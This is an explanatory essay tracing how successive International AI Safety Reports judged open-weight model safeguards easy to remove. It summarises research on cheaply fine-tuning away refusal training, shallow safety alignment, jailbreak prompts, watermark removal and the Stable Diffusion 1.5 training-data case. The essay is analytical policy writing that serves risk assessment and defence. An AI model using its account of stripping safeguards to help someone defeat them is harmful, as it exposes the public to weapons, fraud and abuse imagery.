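# Why the International AI Safety Report judged open-weight safeguards fragile

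## What open weights are, and how the Report reaches its findings

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that handle many different tasks. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Part of it covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say these models greatly benefit research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. They also conclude that the models' safeguards are easier to remove than those of models kept on a developer's servers, that misuse is harder to monitor, and that a developer cannot recall a model after release.

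"Fragile" is shorthand for "more easily removed", the phrase used in the 2026 edition's section on open-weight models, where the word "fragile" does not appear. A model with fragile safeguards may well still refuse when someone downloads it and asks for help with a crime. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove the safeguards, but they worry about highly motivated users who will.

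### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Software converts a user's question into numbers and passes them through the layers, and the weights largely determine the output. Publishing a model's weights means releasing a very large file of these numbers, usually with a little code for running the model.

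A training algorithm sets the weights automatically. It shows the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If θ is the list of all the weights and L(θ) is the error on a batch of examples, one basic training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

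Most of these steps happen during pre-training, when the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model that contains a wide range of information, including dangerous information if the training data contained any.

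Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples. It can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, and developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write prompts designed to trick the model and train it to handle them properly.

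Safety training therefore changes the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, by the same kind of step, and adds no separate component. Anyone who has the numbers can take more steps in another direction, without paying for the original training. Fine-tuning may require few examples. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. That result concerns useful skills, not the removal of safeguards, but it gives a sense of how much less work it can take to change a model than to make one.

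### Degrees of release

A developer can give people partial access to a model instead of keeping it secret or giving it away. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access, with examples that were current when they wrote. The API in the table is an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another.

| Level of access | What people outside the company can do | Example |
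|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they never reach the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune it for their own needs through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
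| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Download the training code and data too, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A fully open model goes one step further than BLOOM, letting anyone use, change and pass on its weights, data and code without restriction. "Open source" properly refers to models at that end of the scale, though people often apply it to any model they can download. In ordinary software, open source means that the human-readable code is public and the licence places few conditions on reuse. Most downloadable models fall short on both counts. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with code for running them but not for training them. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a review of the three years after Meta launched Llama 2 in July 2023, describes Llama 2 as "never open source".

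The software term also fits badly because an AI model has more parts than a program does. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* groups the parts into code, documentation and data, counting weights as data, and a developer can open some while closing others. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open source AI, takes a stricter line. Its paper *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that weights alone do not give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify an AI system. People in the field still disagree about which components a developer must release to call a model open source.

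For safeguards, the important distinction is between the fourth and fifth rows of the table. A missing dataset makes it harder for a scientist to work out why a model behaves as it does, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to change that behaviour, since the weights are enough to run the model and train it further.

Fine-tuning through an API is a borderline case. The customer can change how the model behaves, and researchers have used such services to get round safeguards on closed models. But the weights stay on the company's servers, where staff can monitor the training and withdraw access.

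### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards that developers have "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that operate while the model is in use. Most of the difference between open and closed models follows from this distinction.

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard built into a model's weights. It changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but may leave the knowledge needed to answer it intact. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove that knowledge by training a finished model to lose its ability in a specific field, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training begins, so the model has less of it to learn from. Because these safeguards are in the weights, anyone who downloads the model downloads them too.

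External safeguards are programs and people, separate from the model, that help prevent its misuse. Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to culture a lethal virus. An input filter can block the question before the model processes it. If the model starts to answer, an output filter can catch the response. The company can keep a record of the exchange, look for a pattern in the user's other conversations and close the account. Some companies also check who their customers are before granting access.

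Now suppose that the same person runs an open-weight model on a computer at home. The software loads the weights, takes the question and prints the answer. There is no filter unless the user installs one, and no company keeps a log or can close an account. The user needs no special skill to avoid these controls. External tools can still be worth releasing with an open-weight model, because a business that builds a product on it may want them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them "trivial" for a user with access to the model to disable, and leaves output filters out of its catalogue of open-weight safeguards for that reason.

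The same property is part of the appeal of open weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists private hosting among their benefits because no data goes back to the model's provider. A hospital may want this privacy for its patients' records. But the provider also can't see what a criminal does with the model, and no developer can give this privacy to hospitals without also giving it to criminals.

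So on a home computer, the only safeguards are those in the weights, and they are imperfect even when nobody alters them. One initiative collected more than 60,000 prompts that led leading models to break their developers' rules. A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, or ask in a language that was rare in the training data. Companies with closed models add further defences, such as filters that may stop what the model failed to refuse, and fix weaknesses as they find them. Someone with a private copy faces only the model's own safeguards and can try as many prompts as they like, unobserved.

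That person can also change the weights. Casper and colleagues call this tampering, though Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines the word as secret interference while a system is being developed. Tampering in Casper's sense includes harmful fine-tuning, in which the user trains the model on examples of answers it was supposed to refuse. Casper and colleagues write that such training can undo any model's safeguards, given enough data and steps, and that a practical defence can at most make the work onerous. If they are right, the useful question about a trained-in safeguard is how much work it takes to remove, and the experiments that researchers had published by early 2024 indicated that it took very little.

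### How the Report is made

The Report's mandate comes from the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, in which governments committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. A day later, the UK government published a statement by the chair of the summit, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In it, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support an international report. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. He has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

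The statement also required the writers to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Formal rules followed in February 2024. The UK government said the rules' principles were inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an Expert Advisory Panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback only, and the writers decided what to do with it. The 2026 panel's list includes the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, among them China but not the United States. Company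 reviewers included Meta and OpenAI, which have released open-weight models, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed ones.

The Report's writers ran no experiments of their own, so a finding about safeguards is only as strong as the papers behind it. Stephen Casper, who was in the Report's writing group, is also the first author of the technical paper on open-weight risks, and Bengio is a co-author. Agreement between the two works is reassuring about how the writers read the literature, but the two are not independent judgments.

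The Report is barred from giving policy advice, which explains some of its tone. It describes the benefits and risks of open weights and says that choices about them depend on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate, but it does not tell governments to permit or prohibit anything. It comes closest to an instruction when it says that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks" if they are to avoid catastrophic harm.

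There have been two full editions, an interim one and two shorter Key Updates:

- **May 2024:** the interim edition, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for the AI Seoul Summit.
- **29 January 2025:** the first full Report, for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month.
- **15 October 2025:** the first Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk.
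- **25 November 2025:** the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- **3 February 2026:** the second full Report, for the AI Impact Summit in India.

The Report began issuing Key Updates because a yearly schedule was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published with the first update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that no single annual report could keep up with the field. The gap still exists in the 2026 edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025. It therefore does not cover Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that OpenUK described in July 2026 as a challenger to the best frontier models.

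## 2023 to May 2024: safety training proves cheap to remove

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, two groups of researchers reported that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals. Meta had released Llama 2 that July, including chat versions it had worked hard to train to refuse harmful requests. Because the weights were downloadable, anyone could test how well that training held up.

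### What the experiments found

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights. The resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities on two others. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which considered both Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, found that a few harmful examples could degrade a model's safety training.

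Several other groups got similar results around the same time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this literature and lists Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, and Yang and colleagues, who needed roughly 100 examples. By July 2024, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost of removing the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's next model, at under $2.50.

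Each of these results is fairly narrow, because a refusal test uses a fixed list of requests, and a model that stops refusing those may still refuse others. But the groups used different models and different amounts of data, and they all found the safeguards easy to remove.

Zhan and colleagues got the same result with GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. So the weakness is in the safety training itself, and closed models have it too. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, open weights make removal far cheaper and irreversible. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the developer also loses the chance to inspect the fine-tuning data.

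### Why so little training is enough

Safety training mostly changes when a model shows an ability, while the ability itself stays in the weights. One reason is that fine-tuning uses a very small amount of human feedback compared with the trillions of data points used in pre-training. The Report's interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), makes this comparison and concludes that the feedback may be "unable to fully remove harmful knowledge or capabilities".

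Research on what fine-tuning does inside a model supports this. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which they call a "wrapper", that makes it look as though the capabilities have changed. When they trained the model further on a task that needed a hidden capability, the capability came back after relatively few examples.

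That explains why there is something left to bring back. Qi and colleagues offered an explanation of why the refusals themselves give way so easily in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), published in June 2024. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it chooses each token in the light of the question and everything it has written so far. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

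P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few factors in that product. It makes the model very likely to open with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't", and a refusal is the most natural way to continue from there. The model therefore behaves safely in ordinary use, even though the training has done little to the later factors. In principle, safety training could lower every factor for a harmful answer, so that the model would be unlikely to continue such an answer even after starting it.

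If an answer starts some other way, the model generates the rest much as it would have before safety training, and it is unlikely to stop. Someone fine-tuning the model therefore has only a small change to undo, which would explain why a few examples can be enough.

Qi and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma from before and after safety training. They chose these models because they thought the models' safety training came closest to that of leading closed models. Based on the same argument, they also designed a remedy, a modified form of fine-tuning that holds the first few tokens of a response steady while the rest of the model changes.

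Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from the usual way of training and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 unsafe answers. Over the first 128 tokens, staged training had about three times the total effect of a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that get past the opening of an answer.

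If Jain and colleagues are right, though, extending a refusal over more tokens leaves the underlying knowledge intact, and someone with the weights can recover it by training the model further. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have kinds of depth they did not measure. Researchers have since built defences specifically against tampering, but as late as November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the second Key Update, cited work that reversed such techniques with fewer than 100 examples.

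### Weakening a model by accident

Qi and colleagues also found in their 2023 paper that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened the models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. This finding is more troubling for ordinary businesses, because they could do this without intending to.

Suppose a law firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on contracts. Unless the firm adds examples of refusals, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so its refusals can weaken. The model becomes better at contracts but also somewhat more likely to help with a crime, and the firm may never notice because its lawyers have no reason to ask for that kind of help.

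Qi and colleagues concluded that even impeccable safety training may not last through a customer's fine-tuning. A developer's safety tests are therefore a much weaker guide to the versions other people make than to the model as released, and making such versions is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. A company that adapts a model would do well to rerun the safety tests afterwards.

This also means that some users will partly remove safeguards without meaning to. Accidental removal is presumably less dangerous, since these users aren't looking for harmful answers, but it can still matter if they make the weakened model available to the public.

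### The cost of making a model and of unmaking its safeguards

The gap between these removal costs and the cost of building a model is enormous. Taking $200 million as a cautious reading of the hundreds of millions of dollars cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the $200 that Lermen and colleagues give as their upper limit:

$200,000,000 ÷ $200 = 1,000,000

On these figures, making a leading model costs at least a million times as much as removing a model's safety training. At the $2.50 reported in *Badllama 3*, the ratio is 80 million to one.

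These ratios are rough because they compare the cost of training one model with the cost of removing safeguards from others. The $200 million is a recent figure for a leading system, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 are older and may have cost much less to train. Removing the safeguards from a much larger model would presumably cost more.

Comparing computing time avoids the problem of changing prices. According to the interim report, Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 chips for 50 days, or about 7.4 million chip-hours. *Badllama 3* reports removing the safety training from the larger Llama 3 in 45 minutes on a single chip, so the ratio is about ten million to one. PaLM has nearly eight times as many weights and ran on different hardware, so only the ratio's order of magnitude is meaningful, but no reasonable correction would bring the two figures close.

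Developers pay for human labour as well as computing. Fine-tuning takes more of that labour than any other stage of training, and the interim report says that modern models need millions of instances of human feedback, often from thousands of contract workers. Yang and colleagues needed about 100 examples to undo the safety part of that work. Developers therefore used more than ten thousand times as many examples, though the ratio for safety alone would be lower because much of the feedback goes into making a model helpful.

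The developer's task is also harder in another way. Safety training has to teach a model to recognise harmful requests on every subject and in every phrasing, without refusing innocent questions. Someone removing the safeguards can ignore these distinctions, because they only need a model that answers everything.

Removing safety training has also been taking less computing time. *Badllama 3* estimates that it took hundreds of hours of chip time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the drop to better algorithms. Researchers developed efficient fine-tuning so that people with little money could adapt large models, and it works equally well for removing safety training.

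### The interim report of May 2024

The interim report appeared in May 2024, after the first removal experiments but before *Badllama 3* and the paper on shallow tokens. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The United States had a nominee at that point. Bengio kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, but said he would invite evidence from them for the next edition.

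Its discussion of open weights is brief and cautious. It covers only systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, and the three it names (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) were all closed, which may be part of the reason. It calls models such as Llama 3 "open-source", notes that scientists are still discussing their advantages and disadvantages for managing risk, and says it will not go into these in detail.

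The May 2024 report's most important sentence on safeguards appears in a passage on how developers fail to prevent harmful behaviour: "Users can circumvent general-purpose AI model safeguards with relative ease". The sentence covers all general-purpose models, and the example that follows is jailbreaking, which means getting round safeguards with cleverly written prompts. But the two papers cited in support, the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues and the one by Zhan and colleagues, are both about fine-tuning, and Zhan and colleagues studied a closed model. The report therefore used evidence that fine-tuning removes safeguards to make a point about all models. The passage does not add, as the 2026 edition does, that safeguards are easier to remove when the weights are open.

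They already had a low opinion of safety training in general. They write that no existing method could ensure a model would be harmless in all circumstances, and that attackers could usually weaken a model's safeguards with "low to moderate effort". They also say that a good unlearning method should withstand small amounts of fine-tuning, and that existing methods often fail to work robustly.

They are firmer about release. Drawing on Seger and colleagues, they write that once a model is open, there is "no practical way to erase the model from the market" if it turns out to have faults or to be useful to criminals. But they add that more people can examine an open model and find its faults, and somebody can then repair them and encourage users to switch to the new version. People can also customise the model, and their versions may not share its flaws.

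Repairs work for faults, because people who use a faulty model generally want it fixed. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime has no reason to install the repaired version, and the writers accept that neither repairs nor customisation "can prevent deliberate malicious use". They say the seriousness of this problem depends on what the model adds beyond existing closed models and technologies such as internet search. They also say they have not assessed the overall impact of open models.

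Panel members could record disagreements, but only Ireland's nominee did. He thought the report's tone was too negative and wanted more on social impacts and human rights. He did not object to the report's discussion of open models.

### How much the models of 2023 could do

The removal experiments measured whether a model would answer, not how useful the answer would be to a criminal. A model with a 1% refusal rate attempts nearly every request, but its instructions for making a weapon will be vague if it lacks detailed information. Lermen and colleagues found that general ability survived, but this means only that their altered model was about as capable as Llama 2, which was not very capable by later standards.

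According to the interim report, even the best systems could hack a highly insecure website on their own but failed at longer attacks that required planning. The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. In biology, the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI made it easier to obtain dangerous pathogens than the internet did. The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for lack of research.

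The limit on the models' ability is much less reassuring about scams and abusive images than about weapons, because scams and abusive images need much less skill and the models were already good enough for them. The interim report treats fraud and fake images of real people, including sexual images of children, as relatively well documented. Safeguards on image models could be even weaker than those on chatbots. According to Seger and colleagues, deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

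Fine-tuning can add skills to a released model as well as remove its refusals, though Seger and colleagues expected adding skills to be harder than removing a filter because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. According to the interim report, improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's score on a particular test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards may therefore be able to make it more capable too, though this would probably cost more than $200.

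Lermen and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights should assess what the model could do after fine-tuning. Testing it only with its safeguards in place can be misleading, because if it refuses to answer a question about explosives, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provided free software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards.

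Such a test would probably have shown that the models of 2023 could give only limited help with weapons. Safeguards played no part in those limits, which developers were working hard to overcome. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, according to the interim report, while the cost of removing safety training was approaching zero.

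## January 2025: the first full Report and why a release cannot be undone

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists open-weight models among the topics added since the interim report. The interim report, published in May 2024, gave the subject little more than a paragraph. The first full edition, published in January 2025 with 96 contributors, gives it a section of its own. Companies also reviewed this edition, as Bengio had said they would, including Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models.

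### What the writers added

The interim report had discussed the safeguards of all models together, but the first full International AI Safety Report compared open and closed models directly. It said that both kinds can refuse requests, but that the safeguards on open models are easier to remove. According to the Report, someone with the weights and the code for running the model can get around the developer's safeguards, including limits on training data, although later editions were more hopeful about those limits. The same person can also fine-tune the model to make it better at a harmful task.

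The International AI Safety Report also says that a developer may find misuse of an open-weight model "difficult or impossible" to monitor or mitigate. It is more specific about recall than the May 2024 version, saying that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" because many different people will have made their own.

The Report also told policymakers that certain rules cannot work for open models. A government can require a chatbot company to watermark its text by building a slight statistical pattern into the choice of words, which a detector can recognise later. Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove the watermark, and nobody yet knows how to make one that can't be removed. Limits on fine-tuning also fail, because the training happens on the user's own machine.

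The Report mentions one design, retrieval models, that might make release less of an all-or-nothing decision. These models let a developer separate safe capabilities from unsafe ones, so the developer might publish the safe ones and restrict the others. But they handle changes of context poorly and need access to the source data. The Report describes technical remedies for open-weight risks in general as "still emerging".

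### Copies, and models made from copies

A model's weights make a large file, but not too large to carry around. Bengio and his co-writers point out that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. In a common format each of its 405 billion weights takes up two bytes:

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

A one-terabyte stick has room for that, and compressed versions are smaller.

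To undo a release, the developer would have to find and delete every copy. Anyone who still has one can duplicate it without loss, any number of times, and give it to a friend or upload it under another name. Even if 99% of downloaders deleted the file, the supply would shrink only temporarily. The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describes distribution channels ranging from mainstream platforms such as Hugging Face to forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities.

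Many of the copies will also have changed, because people download open-weight models to adapt them. An adapted model starts out with all the flaws of the original, and the January 2025 edition gives biases and vulnerabilities to particular attacks as examples. If the developer later fixes a flaw and publishes new weights, the models already fine-tuned from the old weights still have it.

Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned an open-weight model to write medical notes, and the developer later discovers that the model tends to play down symptoms in women. The developer publishes a corrected version. To benefit, the clinic has to hear about the correction, repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, check the results and replace the old system. That is a fair amount of work for a small organisation, and the International AI Safety Report says there is no guarantee that downstream developers will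 do it.

The January 2025 edition notes that weaknesses found in open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. Only the host of a closed model can repair such a weakness for everyone. If researchers discovered a string of characters that made both an open model and a closed model answer harmful questions, the closed model's host could block the string the same afternoon and retrain the model later, and customers would get the repair whether they wanted it or not. The open model's developer could also publish a repaired version, but all the existing copies would still respond to the string.

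The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers update their models and attackers look for the next weakness. The host of a closed model does not always stop attackers, but it can keep fixing weaknesses for as long as it offers the service, whereas a developer that has released its weights can only fix them in its next model.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot close the account of someone who misuses it, so it has to rely on the licence. Some licences, such as the Responsible AI License (RAIL), prohibit harmful uses. Bengio et al. expect the threat of legal liability to deter some people, but they note that a licence does not physically prevent misuse. To enforce the licence, a developer would first need to identify the user, who may be anonymous and in another country.

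Researchers are trying to make that first step easier. Developers can put an identifying pattern into a model's weights, and other methods test whether one model was fine-tuned from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that making these techniques survive changes to the model is still an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among the things the field needs. These tools would help an investigator trace a model's origin, but they would not remove the model from anyone's computer.

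### Time and a released safeguard

This matters more because the safeguards in a released model can't be relied on to last. A developer can test them only against attacks known on the day of release, and the weights stay available afterwards.

The problem can be put as a formula. Let M(t) be the set of removal methods that people have published by time t, and c(m) the cost of using method m on a particular model. Then the cost of removing that model's safeguards is the cost of the cheapest method:

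C(t) = min c(m), for m in M(t)

Researchers add methods to the set and rarely remove one. The released weights never change, so a method that works on them once will keep working. C(t) can therefore fall but cannot rise. The host of a closed model can raise C(t) by changing the weights or adding a filter that makes the cheapest method useless. The falling estimates in *Badllama 3* suggest how quickly the cost can drop.

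Even a good safeguard looks weaker on this view. If it had an 80% chance of lasting any given year unbroken, it would have about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five. The 80% is an illustration, and probably generous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers can consistently develop new attacks that succeed against the most advanced models, including ones whose developers are still defending them.

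The model can also become more capable after its release, as the interim report had noted. The full Report discusses a newer way to do this, inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing time to work on each problem. A test on release day measures what the model can do with the tools available then, so it may underestimate what the same weights can do two years later.

For this reason, the January 2025 edition says that risk assessments may need regular updating. Updates are useful for a closed model because the company can restrict access if a result is worrying. Once the weights are public, other people can use a worrying result to prepare, but the company can no longer limit who has the model.

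The International AI Safety Report says that risks can also fall over time, as AI becomes more reliable or helps people build better defences. If an old model can exploit a software flaw, the danger shrinks once most users have installed the patch. Other harms have no comparable fix. An image generator that can produce sexual images of children remains just as harmful years after its release.

### The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5

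Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from written descriptions. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company Runway created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. The models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a very large public dataset of images and captions compiled by the non-profit LAION.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of whether this dataset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He used four methods. Cryptographic hashes are digital fingerprints that match exact copies of known abuse images. Perceptual hashes, from a system called PhotoDNA, also match resized or slightly altered copies. A nearest-neighbour search finds the images in a dataset that most resemble a given one, and machine-learning classifiers estimate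 whether an uncatalogued image is CSAM. 404 Media reported that the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checkers had confirmed 1,008.

LAION responded by taking down LAION-5B and an earlier dataset, and later put a cleaned version online. These steps were useful for models that had yet to be trained, but they did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on the original data and kept whatever it had learned from it.

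How much the abuse images contributed is uncertain. The Stanford researchers, quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, caution that the images' presence does not necessarily have a drastic effect on what a model produces. A model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity and about children from separate, legal pictures. The researchers still thought the images probably had some influence, and they were particularly concerned about pictures that appeared in the dataset many times, because repetition reinforces the likeness of specific victims. Cleaner data might therefore have spared those victims some harm without preventing the model from producing abuse images. Either way, every copy of version 1.5 has the same problem because it has the same weights.

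Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution. The Stanford study had called one of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, the most popular for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that this model stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it in August 2024, eight months after the study. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained, so it is not clear that the study was the reason.

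Removing the model from Hugging Face took down the official download page but left the copies that people already had. IEEE Spectrum names Civitai as another platform that had been hosting the model. In a notice titled *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told anyone still relying on Runway's version that it was gone and that they should use another one. One notice is thin evidence of how people reacted, and nobody can count the files on private computers. But one would expect this reaction when a popular model disappears from a website and its users have work to finish, most of it presumably harmless.

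The wider pattern is better documented. Bengio and his co-writers cite several studies showing that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased abuse images of children and sexual images of adults made without their consent. In November 2025, more than a year after Runway's withdrawal, the second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its sources include the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which both combat such material.

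That finding shows that the harm continued on a large enough scale for open models to lead the ranking, and the word "modified" means that people had changed these models after release. The finding covers the whole class of models, so it cannot be used to work out how many of the images came from version 1.5. The withdrawal may have prevented some abuse, but there is no way to know what would have happened if the model had stayed up.

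### What a takedown can still do

The January 2025 Report says that when platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, copies become harder to find, which is enough to stop many casual users who are looking for an easy way to cause harm. A well-motivated person would still get hold of a copy.

How much a takedown helps depends on the harm. If many of the people causing it are opportunists with little technical skill, removing the download page could prevent a good deal of it. Someone trying to make a biological weapon is likely to be more persistent, and a single success could be catastrophic. A takedown on the first day would limit how many people have the model, but developers usually learn about serious faults later, partly because outside researchers need time with the model to find them. Even a late takedown may stop some businesses from building new products on a model with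 a known fault.

Platforms can also remove derived models, but they have to identify each one, and its owner can upload it again to a less strict platform. The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, cites analyses that found many open-weight models fine-tuned for specific harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, argues that developers should have to meet concrete, testable safety criteria before releasing a model, and that a model which cannot be released safely should not be released. The first proposal seems right, because a permanent mistake justifies more effort to avoid it. The second is harder to apply, because no test can show that a safeguard will withstand methods nobody has invented yet. Read strictly, it would rule out almost any model capable of serious harm, however useful, and *Beyond the Binary*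 itself favours releasing models in tiers over a simple choice between open and closed. Governments and developers must therefore judge how much harm a model could do without its safeguards and weigh that against the benefits of releasing it.

### When the weights get out without a release

A closed model's weights are also a file that somebody can steal or leak. Once a copy is outside the developer's control, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published the weights. Bengio and his co-writers mention reports that Llama 3.1 405B leaked before its official release. That leak can't have made much lasting difference, since Meta was about to publish the weights anyway. The theft of a model that its developer meant to keep closed would be more serious.

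A closed model may depend heavily on external safeguards, and a thief gets the model without them. A developer that assumed these safeguards would always be in place may have put less effort into ones that stay with the weights. The January 2025 edition therefore suggests that developers of closed models plan for leaks, and notes that protections designed for open-weight models would probably help with leaked ones too.

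A stolen model is likely to spread less widely at first than a released one, because a thief may prefer to keep a valuable model secret. Secrecy limits how many people can misuse the model, but the developer may not discover the theft for some time. If the thief later posts the weights online, the model can spread as widely as a released one.

Companies can at least try to prevent theft. According to the second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported stronger security measures in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. The update also cites a study which found that AI companies had done best at keeping their earlier voluntary promises on measures such as watermarking, and worst on securing their models' weights.

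## Marginal risk: weighing a release against its benefits, 2024 to 2026

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. The experiments on removing safeguards show what a criminal can get out of an open-weight model, but not whether the criminal needed the model in the first place. Someone planning an email scam can ask a stripped model to write the message, but he can also write it himself, copy one from the web or talk a closed chatbot into helping. If R is the expected harm of one kind over a year, then:

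marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

The second term is the baseline, and much of the argument over open weights turns on what belongs in it.

### From a policy brief to a six-step test

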